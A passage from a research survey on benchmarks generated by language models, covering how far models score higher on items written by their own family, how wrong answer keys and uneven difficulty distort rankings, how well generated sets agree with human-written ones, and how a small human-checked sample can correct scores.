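Each model ranked itself first. The researchers had no human ranking of these translations, so they measured self-preference as the rank a model gave itself minus the average rank the other two gave it. For Claude, this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55, and a more negative number means stronger self-preference. The measure probably exaggerates the effect, because when GPT's test moves GPT up, it tends to move Claude down, which widens the gap between the rank Claude gives itself and the ranks it gets from the others.

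The researchers repeated the comparison with a specialised translation-scoring model as the grader, to separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it. The bias shrank from −0.26 to −0.12 for Gemini, from −0.29 to −0.24 for GPT and from −0.55 to −0.09 for Claude. Most of GPT's advantage therefore came from the texts it wrote, while most of Claude's came from its grading.

Models seem to do better on texts they wrote mainly when those texts are repetitive. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did.

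Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by selecting more varied texts. For each text, they measured the overlap in short character sequences with the same model's other texts and averaged the five highest values. They then kept the 50 texts with the lowest averages. With the specialised grader, this removed Claude's small bias when compared with 50 texts chosen at random, but Gemini's fell only from −0.21 to −0.17 and GPT's from −0.24 to −0.20.

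Changing the language made more difference. Biases ranged from −0.15 to +0.14 when the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, and from −0.16 to −0.62 when they wrote in those languages for translation into English. The models' English was varied, and no model's writing had an obvious pattern of its own. A set of open-ended chat questions gave similar results, although GPT-4.1 still had a bias of −0.21 in English. The larger biases in Bemba and Aymara are awkward for benchmark developers, because a shortage of tests in a language is among the best reasons to generate one.

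The three models agreed much more when they ranked weaker open models. In Bemba, all three put Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third, although GPT rated Qwen somewhat lower than the others did. Gemini and Gemma both come from Google, but Gemini didn't rank Gemma any higher than GPT did. None of the open models had written or graded the test, and the differences between them were large enough to outweigh a small bias.

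### Small family effects and uneven difficulty

Zheng and colleagues, who had several models write tests in four fields, found that family effects were measurable but "typically modest in aggregate". They compared a family's accuracy on items from its own models with its accuracy on everyone else's. Their English computer science test had the widest range of generators:

| Family | Own items | Other items | Gap in points | Gap adjusted for difficulty |
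|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 93.6% | 91.0% | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | 88.8% | 87.0% | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | 88.8% | 87.3% | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama | 83.3% | 82.3% | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | 91.5% | 90.8% | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Grok | 92.7% | 92.6% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 | 86.4% | 89.5% | −3.1 | +1.1 |
| Claude | 79.0% | 88.1% | −9.1 | −6.1 |

Zheng and colleagues warn that a gap can arise because a family wrote harder items. The last column adjusts for this using the whole panel's average on each generator's items. Qwen3 wrote the hardest set, and the adjustment turns its apparent disadvantage into a small advantage. Every family except Claude is then within about 1.2 points of zero. The adjustment is approximate because the panel averages leave out items that a model had to grade.

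Two things probably explain why these gaps are smaller than Yuan and colleagues' estimates. Zheng and colleagues removed items when a checking model judged the answer key wrong, which reduced what seems to be the main source of self-bias. Most scores were also close to 90%, which left little room for an advantage to show.

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) used answer keys that did not come from a language model. Its questions ask whether a version of a software package satisfies a rule such as "at least 2.0 but below 3". Claude, GPT and Gemini each proposed 60 questions, and the researchers discarded the models' answers. They calculated each answer with two independently written programs and kept the question only if the results matched. Any advantage a model still had on its own questions would have to come from its choice of questions.

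The three GPT and two Claude models scored 3 to 10 points higher on questions written by their own developer's model than on questions written by the other two developers' models, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Gemini scored 14 points lower on its own questions, and this difference was statistically significant.

Uneven difficulty could explain nearly all of this. If Gemini's questions were 14 points harder for every model, and no model had an advantage on its own questions, Gemini would score 14 points lower on its own questions than on the others. A GPT or Claude model would appear to do 7 points better on its own, because half of the questions it was compared on would come from Gemini. The actual average difference for these models was about 6 points. Chen and Liu's results are consistent with no self-bias, though a test with only 60 questions per writer could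 miss a bias of a few points.

An average near zero can also hide large differences between models. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests models on tasks that require software tools, reports an average own-family advantage of only 0.5 points. But GPT-5.4 mini scored 28.2 points higher on its own family's tasks, and MiniMax M3 scored 19.0 points lower. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest. With those family tasks removed, it fell from a clear second place to level with the third-placed model. These gaps aren't adjusted for difficulty either, so some may not be due to favouritism.

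Several other checks are too limited to settle the question:

- *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 35.5% on its own items and 36.7% and 36.0% on items from Gemini and Qwen. This is reassuring, but equal scores could hide an advantage if GPT's items were harder.
- *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not a GPT model, came first on a test written by GPT-4o. Claude could have come first even if the test favoured GPT models by several points.
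- *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) found that GPT-5 completed 30.2% of tasks built with GPT-5 mini, 51.9% of those built with GPT-4.1 and 26.4% of those built with Claude Sonnet 4. The two GPT sets differ far more from each other than the GPT-5 mini set does from Claude's, which suggests a large difference in difficulty. The experiment tested only GPT-5.
- *UniCode* (2025) compared six models on programming problems from o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found a correlation of 0.984 between the two sets of scores. But correlation isn't very sensitive to a bonus for one model. If six models score 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on one test, and the only change on another is 5 extra points for the model at 40%, the correlation is still 0.994.

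### Large gaps on items that people had checked

Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against concluding that the effect is generally small, in *You Really Didn't Get That?*. They collected indirect or joking comments from Chinese social media and had eight models write multiple-choice questions about what the comments meant. Human annotators removed about a quarter of the questions, repaired some and confirmed the answer keys of the 4,735 that remained. The same eight models then answered these questions.

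The last column of this table averages the other seven models' scores on each writer's items, which gives a better idea of how hard the items are.

| Model | On its own items | On other items | Other seven models on its items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.3% | 63.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.8% | 59.7% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.3% | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 95.9% | 81.4% | 93.0% |
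| Kimi K2.6 | 31.8% | 63.3% | 69.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 88.2% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 80.8% | 72.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.5% | 72.6% | 44.7% |

GPT-5.5 scored 34 points higher on its own items than on the rest, partly because its items were fairly easy. It beat the other models on those items by 19 points. Claude scored 30 points higher on its own items than on the rest, largely because it wrote easy ones. Llama scored only 9 points higher on its own items than on the rest, but it beat the other models on them by 37 points.

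Wrong answer keys can't explain leads this large. On a random sample of the items, people's answers matched the key 90.8% of the time. Even if every mismatch came from a wrong key and a model repeated all of its own mistakes, the model would gain only about 9 points. Hong and colleagues suggest that models may benefit from their own phrasing, style of answer options or preferred distinctions. A joke can have several defensible readings, and an annotator may accept the writer's reading without having chosen it independently.

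I would still be cautious about the exact sizes. Kimi did far worse on its own items than any other model did, and the paper doesn't explain why. Four models have exactly the same score, 88.65%, on GPT's items, and a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters beat all the frontier models. The results show that human checking doesn't guarantee a fair test, but they are a poor guide to how large the advantage will be elsewhere.

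### What carries over to factoid items

None of these experiments measured self-bias on short factual questions that a fine-tuned model had written from passages, but the differences between them give some idea of what to expect.

How much a model gains on a test it wrote depends on the task, because some tasks let the writer decide more of the answer. A model that writes a question about a joke also decides which interpretation is correct, whereas the source passage usually determines the answer to a question about a date. Factoid questions should also avoid most of the grading bias in Xu and colleagues' experiment, because their answers are short and fixed.

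Wrong keys can still favor a related model, which might gain 1.4 points if 10% of the keys were wrong, according to the previous section's estimate from shared errors in multiple-choice tests. At the same rates of agreement, reducing wrong keys to 3% would cut the gain to about 0.4 points. Better keys therefore make the ranking more accurate, as well as the scores. The gain is likely to be larger in a language that the generator handles poorly, because the questions will be more repetitive and the generator will probably misread more passages.

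The factual part of the benchmark in *EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest published case to passage-based factoid items. Qwen3 30B wrote multiple-choice questions from research articles on tropical diseases, and the text had to directly support every correct option. Three models from other families then checked each option.

The generator didn't get the highest score on its own test. With the article available, it chose exactly the right options for 88.2% of the questions, behind DeepSeek V4 Flash (92.6%), GPT-5 mini (90.5%) and Mistral Large (90.1%). Without the article, it scored 7.6%, against an average of about 12% for all the models. This supports the argument that a model can use a passage to write questions it can't answer from memory. However, the prompt allowed for questions with no right option, so some models may have scored low because they declined to guess.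 There is also no human-written test for comparison, so the generator could still have gained a few points from writing the test.

The choice of facts can also still favour particular families, but perhaps less than one might expect. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) studied models that write questions about documents for use in training. The questions concentrated on the same, most prominent parts of a text even when the prompts differed. Leftover formatting code could also lead models of several families and sizes to write questions about it. If all generators choose the same facts, no family gains much from that choice, but a mixture of generators won't cover the document much better than one.

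### Reducing the advantage in a factoid benchmark

The simplest way to limit the generator's influence is to give it fewer decisions. *Self-Study Reconsidered* found that assigning each question a fixed target reduced the bias towards prominent passages. An answer-first generator suits this approach because a developer can choose sentences at random from every part of the document, extract a name or date from each, and have the generator write only the question.

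*SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about body movements in first-person video, restricts the generator even more. Gemini 2.5 Flash fills in fixed question templates, and rules derive both the right and wrong answers from existing annotations. Factoid questions could be made this way from a reliable table of facts, but not from ordinary prose, where a model would still have to find the answer.

*SOMA* also used Gemini as one of four models that tried to answer the questions without seeing the video, and removed those that Gemini and at least one other model got right. *SOMA* presents this as a safeguard against favouring Gemini, which is also one of the tested models. But removing questions that Gemini can guess lowers Gemini's score in particular, so the filter may put Gemini at a disadvantage instead.

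Mixing generators is more widely useful. A developer who fine-tunes them should start from base models in different families, but the generators may still pick up the same errors if they all learn from the same SQuAD records. Having one model reword another's questions gave inconsistent results in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, and it can change a question's meaning. For example, "When was the lighthouse finished?" might become "When did the lighthouse open?", and a key that was correct for the first question may be wrong for the second. A developer who rewords questions should therefore check the answers after rewording.

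The opposite strategy is to use generators from only one model family, so that any bias favours only that family. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used only DeepSeek models to write and check its programming problems. It considers the resulting bias minimal, but notes that the effect is becoming harder to measure as developers train models on the outputs of other families. This approach works well if the benchmark doesn't need to rank the generator's family. Otherwise, that family's scores need a warning or a second test.

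When several models write the questions, Hong and colleagues' main score for each model leaves out the items it wrote. The models are therefore scored on different items, and a model that wrote easy questions is at a disadvantage because they count toward every other model's score.

In their results, scoring both models on the same items can change the ranking. When each model's own items are left out, GPT-5.5 scores 63.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 59.7%, but GPT's score includes Claude's items, which were easy (GPT got 95% of them right). On only the items from the six other writers, with each writer given equal weight, Claude averages 60% and GPT 57%.

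A fairer method compares each pair of models only on items that neither model, nor any known relative of either, wrote. Comparing models from two generators' families therefore requires at least one more generator, unrelated to both, and each comparison uses only part of the test. With 1,500 items divided equally among three unrelated generators, two models from different generators' families would share only 500 neutral items. Factoid items take little compute to generate, so a developer can usually make up for the smaller number by generating more.

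## Whether generated benchmarks rank models as human-written ones do

Leaving out the items that a model or its relatives wrote makes a comparison fairer, but the ranking could still differ from the one a human-written test would give. Researchers look for such differences with an *agreement test*. They score the same models on a generated set and on a human-written set, then compare the two lists of scores. In this invented example, the generated set is much easier:

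| Model | Human-written set | Generated set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% |
| B | 70% | 93% |
| C | 60% | 88% |
| D | 50% | 90% |
| E | 40% | 84% |

*Pearson correlation* compares the scores and equals 1 when they lie on a straight rising line. Here it is 0.92. *Spearman correlation* compares only the order. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties

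Spearman = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Only C and D change places, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Some studies use *Kendall's tau* instead, which is the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in opposite orders. Here it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

All three numbers look good, yet scores on the generated set are 30 points too high on average. This doesn't affect Pearson correlation, which stays the same when every score rises by the same amount or all the gaps between scores shrink by the same factor. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures the average error, its direction and the *spread*, which is the standard deviation of the generated scores divided by that of the human ones. The spread here is 0.27, so differences between models look about a quarter as large as they do on the human-written set.

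In that project, an AI agent builds a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark and can keep revising it until it ranks a group of known models correctly. Agreement on those models is then weak evidence that the substitute will rank others correctly, so Zhu and colleagues also test it on models the agent never saw. A developer who chooses a generator because its test agreed with human scores also needs to check that agreement on models that weren't used to make the choice.

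### Why high agreement can be easy to get

Suppose a panel has four weak, four middling and four strong models. If a generated test separates the three groups but ranks the models within each group at random, its Spearman correlation with the true order would still average 0.90.

Two benchmarks are more likely to rank a pair of models differently when the models are close in ability. If two models truly score about 70% and differ by 20 points, any two sound tests of 500 items will put them in the same order. With a difference of 2 points and independent sampling errors, two such tests will disagree about the order more than a third of the time. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that shortened benchmarks agreed with full ones more often when the models were further apart. Somebody choosing between two leading models needs to know how often a test orders close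 pairs correctly, and a correlation across models of widely varying ability doesn't show this.

Two tests can rank models similarly without measuring the same ability. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.80 between IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests their understanding of emotions. Good models tend to be good at both. Two tests can also agree because they share a method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that sharing a language-model judge predicted similar results better than measuring the same concept did. If a generated set and a human-written one both reward long answers, or both ask about facts that are common on the web, the shared flaw will raise their agreement and make the generated set look better than it is.

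Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (also published as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*) that agreement testing has no standard procedure. They analyzed more than 40 benchmarks and found that choices researchers often overlook can change the result significantly. Researchers who report an agreement figure should therefore say which models they compared and what they averaged before correlating.

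### Thirteen generators on twelve datasets

Majurski and Matuszek ran the broadest test of whether results on questions generated from passages agree with results on human-written ones. They took 100 passages from each of twelve datasets that already had human-written questions, including SQuAD, and had 13 models write new questions about them. They also combined questions from five generators into one set. The tested models answered the human-written and generated questions closed-book, without seeing the passages.

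| Generator | Multiple choice: Pearson / Spearman | Open-ended: Pearson / Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of five | 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 / 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.42 |

The Spearman and Pearson correlations use different data. For Spearman, the researchers averaged each model's scores over all the datasets and compared the order of the averages. For Pearson, each combination of a model and a dataset is a separate point, so the result also reflects which datasets are hard. Suppose model A scores 40% and model B 45% on a hard human-written set, and 80% and 85% on an easy one. If A scores 50% and B 45% on the generated version of the hard set, and 90% and 85% on that of the easy set, both generated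 sets reverse the order of the models, but the Pearson correlation is still 0.97. This may be how the open-ended mixture can have a Pearson correlation of 0.72 and still order the models rather poorly.

Averaging can also make agreement look stronger. *YourBench* compared eight models' scores on seven MMLU subjects with their scores on its own generated versions of those subjects. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the Pearson correlation was only 0.38. When each model's scores were averaged over the seven subjects, both tests ranked the models in the same order (a Spearman correlation of 1). The generated test therefore reproduced the overall ranking of these eight models but was a poor guide to a model's score in a single subject.

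The open-ended result matters most for factoid questions, which normally have no answer options, but it is the less stable of the two. The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.92 for the open-ended mixture on six of the twelve datasets, apparently with a slightly different panel. Those six include SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, whose questions mostly have short factual answers. The other six include questions about stories, estimation problems, and yes/no questions that a model had converted to another form. Agreement on factoid questions may therefore be higher than 0.61, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

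The small number of models tested adds uncertainty. The published coefficients are consistent with 13 tested models. If those were a random sample of models, the 95% intervals would run from about 0.65 to 0.98 for the multiple-choice mixture and from about 0.03 to 0.88 for the open-ended one.

Models wrote part of the human-written benchmarks used in the comparison. Llama 4 Maverick reworded the original questions, and for most datasets a model also wrote the three wrong options. Maverick was also the best multiple-choice generator, but shared wording doesn't seem to explain its success. On the six datasets where the researchers tried other rewriters, the model rankings from Maverick's generated questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with those from its own rewording, 0.95 with those from Gemma's and 0.98 with those from o4-mini's. Model-written wrong options in both the generated and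 human-written benchmarks could still have raised the agreement for every generator.

### Long questions and easy options

Pearson correlation can fall sharply while the ranking is partly preserved, as happened with GPT-4.1 mini's set, on which every model scored close to 100%. When scores differ by only a point or two, chance results on a few items account for much of the difference. Averaging over twelve datasets removes some of that noise, so Spearman correlation was still 0.75.

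The earlier finding that long questions tend to be easier comes from a plot of each generator's question length against how much higher the tested models scored on its questions than on the human-written set. The length of the answer options showed no such trend. The generators that wrote overly long questions wrote even longer ones in the open-ended format.

Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail helps a model recall the answer, but their example suggests another cause. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote an item about antibiotics in livestock from the same passage. GPT-4.1 mini's question has 37 tokens and presupposes that overuse in livestock speeds up resistance. One of its wrong options is that livestock use doesn't matter, and another is that easy access to antibiotics prevents resistance. A reader can reject both without knowing any biology. Maverick's question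 has 22 tokens, and its wrong options are all plausible mechanisms. The plot compares whole generators, so it can't separate the effect of long questions from that of weak options. Adding clauses to the same items, and removing them, would separate the two effects.

For factoid items without options, only the first cause applies. A developer can limit it by telling the generator to include only enough detail to identify the subject.

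### The same test from textbooks

The textbook experiment avoids two of these problems, because none of the 13 models tested wrote the questions and MMLU-Pro needed no rewording. Majurski and Matuszek compared the models' scores on GPT-OSS-120B's textbook questions with their scores on MMLU-Pro questions in the same six subjects. The Pearson correlation was 0.78 and the Spearman correlation 0.83. A correlation of 0.83 is fairly impressive given that the textbooks didn't cover the same topics as MMLU-Pro, but two different tests of general ability might correlate as strongly, as with IFEval and EQ-Bench.

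In a smaller trial, the researchers generated tests from recent documents and compared the model rankings from two of them, academic papers on prosthetic hands and on benchmarks. The rankings agreed at 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended ones. Generated tests agreed less closely with human-written ones, even though the two papers have almost nothing in common. This shows that the method ranks models consistently, but the consistency could come from biases that the generated tests share.

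*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how high agreement could go by comparing model rankings on 70 benchmarks with rankings on shortened versions of them. Averaged over several ways of choosing the items, the Spearman correlation was 0.93 with a fifth of the items and 0.97 with half. A multiple-choice mixture at 0.91 is not far below that, though the panels of models were different.

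### Retrieval settings and answering models

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tests whether generated questions rank systems that search documents and answer from what they find in the same order as human-written questions do. The study used four datasets: SQuAD, ASQA (a set of ambiguous questions), and two collections of real questions that people had asked a software company's assistants. Each had about 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 from the same documents. The researchers deliberately left out filters such as a round-trip check.

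Their first experiment used GPT-4o mini for all the answers and varied only the search, which could give the model one, five or ten pieces of text, or ten with no minimum relevance. The generated and human-written questions produced mostly similar rankings of these settings. Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to the reference answer.

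The second experiment kept the search the same and compared five answering models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama. Agreement between the rankings from generated and human-written questions was inconsistent. For several combinations of dataset and measure it was close to zero or negative, and where it was negative, the generated questions tended to reverse the ranking from human-written ones.

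The difference between the two experiments fits the argument about MultiOCR-QA that a bonus cancels when a model is compared with itself. GPT-4o may have written questions that suit related models, but in the first experiment a single related model gave every answer. In the second, only three of the five models came from OpenAI, so a bonus could have affected the ranking. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest this bias as one possible cause. Another is that the models' styles differ, so a change in the type of question helps some and hurts others. Measures that ignore the reference answer also gave inconsistent rankings, so differences between the human and generated reference answers can't be the whole explanation.

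These panels are small. With four settings, a random order would reach a tau of 0.67 or more one time in six, and the researchers didn't test for statistical significance. The ranking in the search experiment was also fairly easy to get right, because more text usually helped.

Even there, the generated questions missed a difference between the systems. On most of the human sets, the system that received only one piece of text found relevant material less reliably than the others. On the generated sets it did about as well, presumably because GPT-4o had written each question from a single document. Factoid items have the same limitation, so a developer who tunes a search system on them may conclude that one passage is enough, when real users ask questions that need several.

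A generator fine-tuned on SQuAD's factoid questions would probably have matched the format of the human questions more closely than GPT-4o did. SQuAD's human answers averaged four words in this sample, while GPT-4o wrote questions that called for a sentence of explanation. Nobody has repeated the second experiment with a fine-tuned generator.

### Evidence from search engines

Search researchers have tested one fine-tuned generator, though it writes search queries rather than questions with answer keys. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024), a T5 model trained on real search queries and a prompted GPT-4 each wrote one query for each of a set of passages. Professional assessors then threw out unreasonable queries and those with too few or too many relevant results, keeping 13 of 48 from T5 and 18 of 49 from GPT-4.

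The researchers ranked 31 search systems on these 31 queries and on 51 real ones, varying who decided which results were relevant to the generated queries:

| Relevance judgements for the generated queries | Kendall's tau with the human test |
|---|---|
| Human assessors | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 |
| Only the passage behind each query counts as relevant | 0.16 |

In the last row, a system gets no credit for finding another passage that answers the query just as well, and the resulting ranking is almost unrelated to the human one. A factoid question has the same problem when it has several right answers but the key lists only one.

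GPT-4's judgements produced slightly better agreement than the assessors' did, even though the two often disagreed about individual results. GPT-4 gave the same rating to only 28% of the results that the assessors called perfectly relevant for generated queries. A benchmark can therefore have many questionable labels and still rank a varied set of systems well, as long as the errors affect them all about equally.

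The 2024 study found little or no bias towards systems built on the same model as the generator. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data with a regression that allowed for system type, query difficulty and other factors. GPT-4's judgements raised scores by 0.207 on one common measure, which runs from 0 to 1, and by 0.069 on another. Queries written by GPT-4 raised them by a further 0.059 and 0.030. GPT-4's judgements gave GPT-based systems a smaller extra gain, which was 0.032 on the second measure and too small to distinguish from chance on the first.

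That estimate covers only judging, because the regression has no term for whether GPT-based systems do especially well on queries GPT-4 wrote. The paper's only evidence on this is plots of the scores. The researchers conclude that generated test collections distort absolute scores more than they distort comparisons between systems. This fits the question-answering results, except for van Elburg's second experiment.

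### What a sample of checked items buys

An agreement test needs a human-written set, and many developers generate a benchmark because they don't have one. They can still have people check a sample of the items. The audit of the textbook questions found nine faulty items in 120, and the earlier range for the true rate comes from the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval. For a share *p* found in *n* random items, it is

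[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The reviewers found faults in nine of 120 questions, or 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 13.6%. If they checked four times as many questions and found the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 5.5% and 10.2%. The estimates for single subjects are much less precise. The reviewers found faults in none of the 20 biology questions and two of the 20 chemistry questions, but the intervals are 0% to 16% and 3% to 30%, so the audit doesn't show that the biology questions were better.

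The width of this range also matters for rankings. If a related model repeats wrong answer keys 14 percentage points more often than an unrelated model, as estimated earlier, its unearned lead would be 0.6 points if 4.0% of the keys were wrong and 1.9 points if 13.6% were.

Checked items can also correct the scores themselves. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for combining a few reliable labels with many cheap ones, and *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applied it to testing models. Suppose a model scores 78% on 5,000 generated items that nobody has checked. People check another 200, chosen at random, and correct the keys. On those 200, the model scores 79% with the generated keys and 81% with the corrected ones. The generated keys made it look 2 points worse than it was, so

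estimate = 78% + (81% − 79%) = 80%

The checked sample supplies the correction, and the large set reduces the luck of having drawn 200 easy or hard items. The estimate's variance has a part for each:

variance = (variance of the marks with generated keys) / 5,000 + (variance of the change in marks) / 200

A rise of 2 points on 200 items is a net gain of four marks. If correcting the keys changed only four marks, all from wrong to right, the 95% margin of error is about 2.3 points. If it changed 16, ten from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, the margin is 4.1 points. Using the 200 checked items alone would give a margin of 5.4 points. So the method helps most when the generated keys are already accurate.

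When they are bad, the correction can be so noisy that the developer would do better to ignore the unchecked items. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a weight λ on the generated keys:

estimate = λ × 78% + (81% − λ × 79%)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the checked items. Any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, so the developer can choose the one with the smallest variance. In simulations with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that tuning the weight typically made the intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the original method's.

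Every tested model needs its own correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction may not fit all of them equally well. In the earlier example, correcting the ten wrong keys lowers the related model's score by at least 2 points and can raise the unrelated model's score by up to 8. Applying the same correction to both would preserve the false ranking. The 200 corrected keys, which take the most work to produce, can be reused for every model.

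The sample can draw more heavily on some items than others. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the items into groups, sample each group separately and weight the results by group size. Suppose strong models miss 10% of the items, and 40% of those have wrong keys, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer with time for 200 checks could spend 56 of them on the items the models missed. Compared with an evenly spread sample, this would reduce the margin of error for the overall share of wrong keys from 3.2 points to 2.4, and reviewers would find about 25 wrong keys instead of 12.

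Correcting the answer key doesn't fix poorly chosen questions, such as a set drawn entirely from the first chapter or questions that give away their answers, as GPT-4.1 mini's seem to. The corrected 80% is still the model's score on the questions the generator chose. Items with no single right answer can't have a corrected key, so before they start, reviewers need to set a rule for marking them.

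### When the tested model is better than the keys

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human checking such methods can save. Their proofs are about a judge model that marks another model's answers, but in one of their experiments the judge simply supplies the answer key, as a generator does. If ρ is the correlation between the marks from the judge and the true marks, then the checked items can be worth at most

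1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, however many unchecked items the developer adds. When the judge's marks are no more accurate than the tested model's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so 200 checked items are worth at most 400.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the answer key is wrong on 100 of those 900. The test then marks 200 answers wrong, and only half of them are the model's mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 200 checked items give the precision of 360.

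Dorner and colleagues found that, with older models on MMLU and a chatbot test, the saving was usually less than a factor of two, and often much less. The clear exception was a current flagship model judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks increased the saving slightly.

The limit is looser when the keys are more accurate than the tested model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor is 2/ε. The limit is therefore much tighter on open-book tests than on closed-book ones, because the generator loses the advantage of reading from the passage when the tested model has it too. Suppose a random 3% of the keys are wrong and no model gives the same wrong answers. For a model that answers 50% of the questions correctly without the passage, a set of checked items could be as informative as one about 17 times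 its size. For a model that answers 97% correctly with the passage, it would be as informative as one just under twice its size.

Errors in an answer key can distort rankings more than individual scores. Suppose the key is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Models X and Y both answer those 80 correctly, but X answers only 5 of the other 20 correctly, while Y answers 15. Y is the better model, but every wrong answer on those 20 matches the key, so X scores 95 and Y scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the order always reverses when questions have two options and every tested model is right on every question the judge (the model supplying the key) gets right. In a more realistic trial, they used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU, as the key for the ten best models on a leaderboard. The resulting ranking was badly out of order.

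A generated test could rank today's models much as human-written questions do and still misrank two newer models that both read the passages better than the generator did. Factoid questions offer some protection because they have many possible wrong answers. When the key is wrong for a question, a better model scores below a weaker one only if the weaker model gives the same wrong answer as the key.
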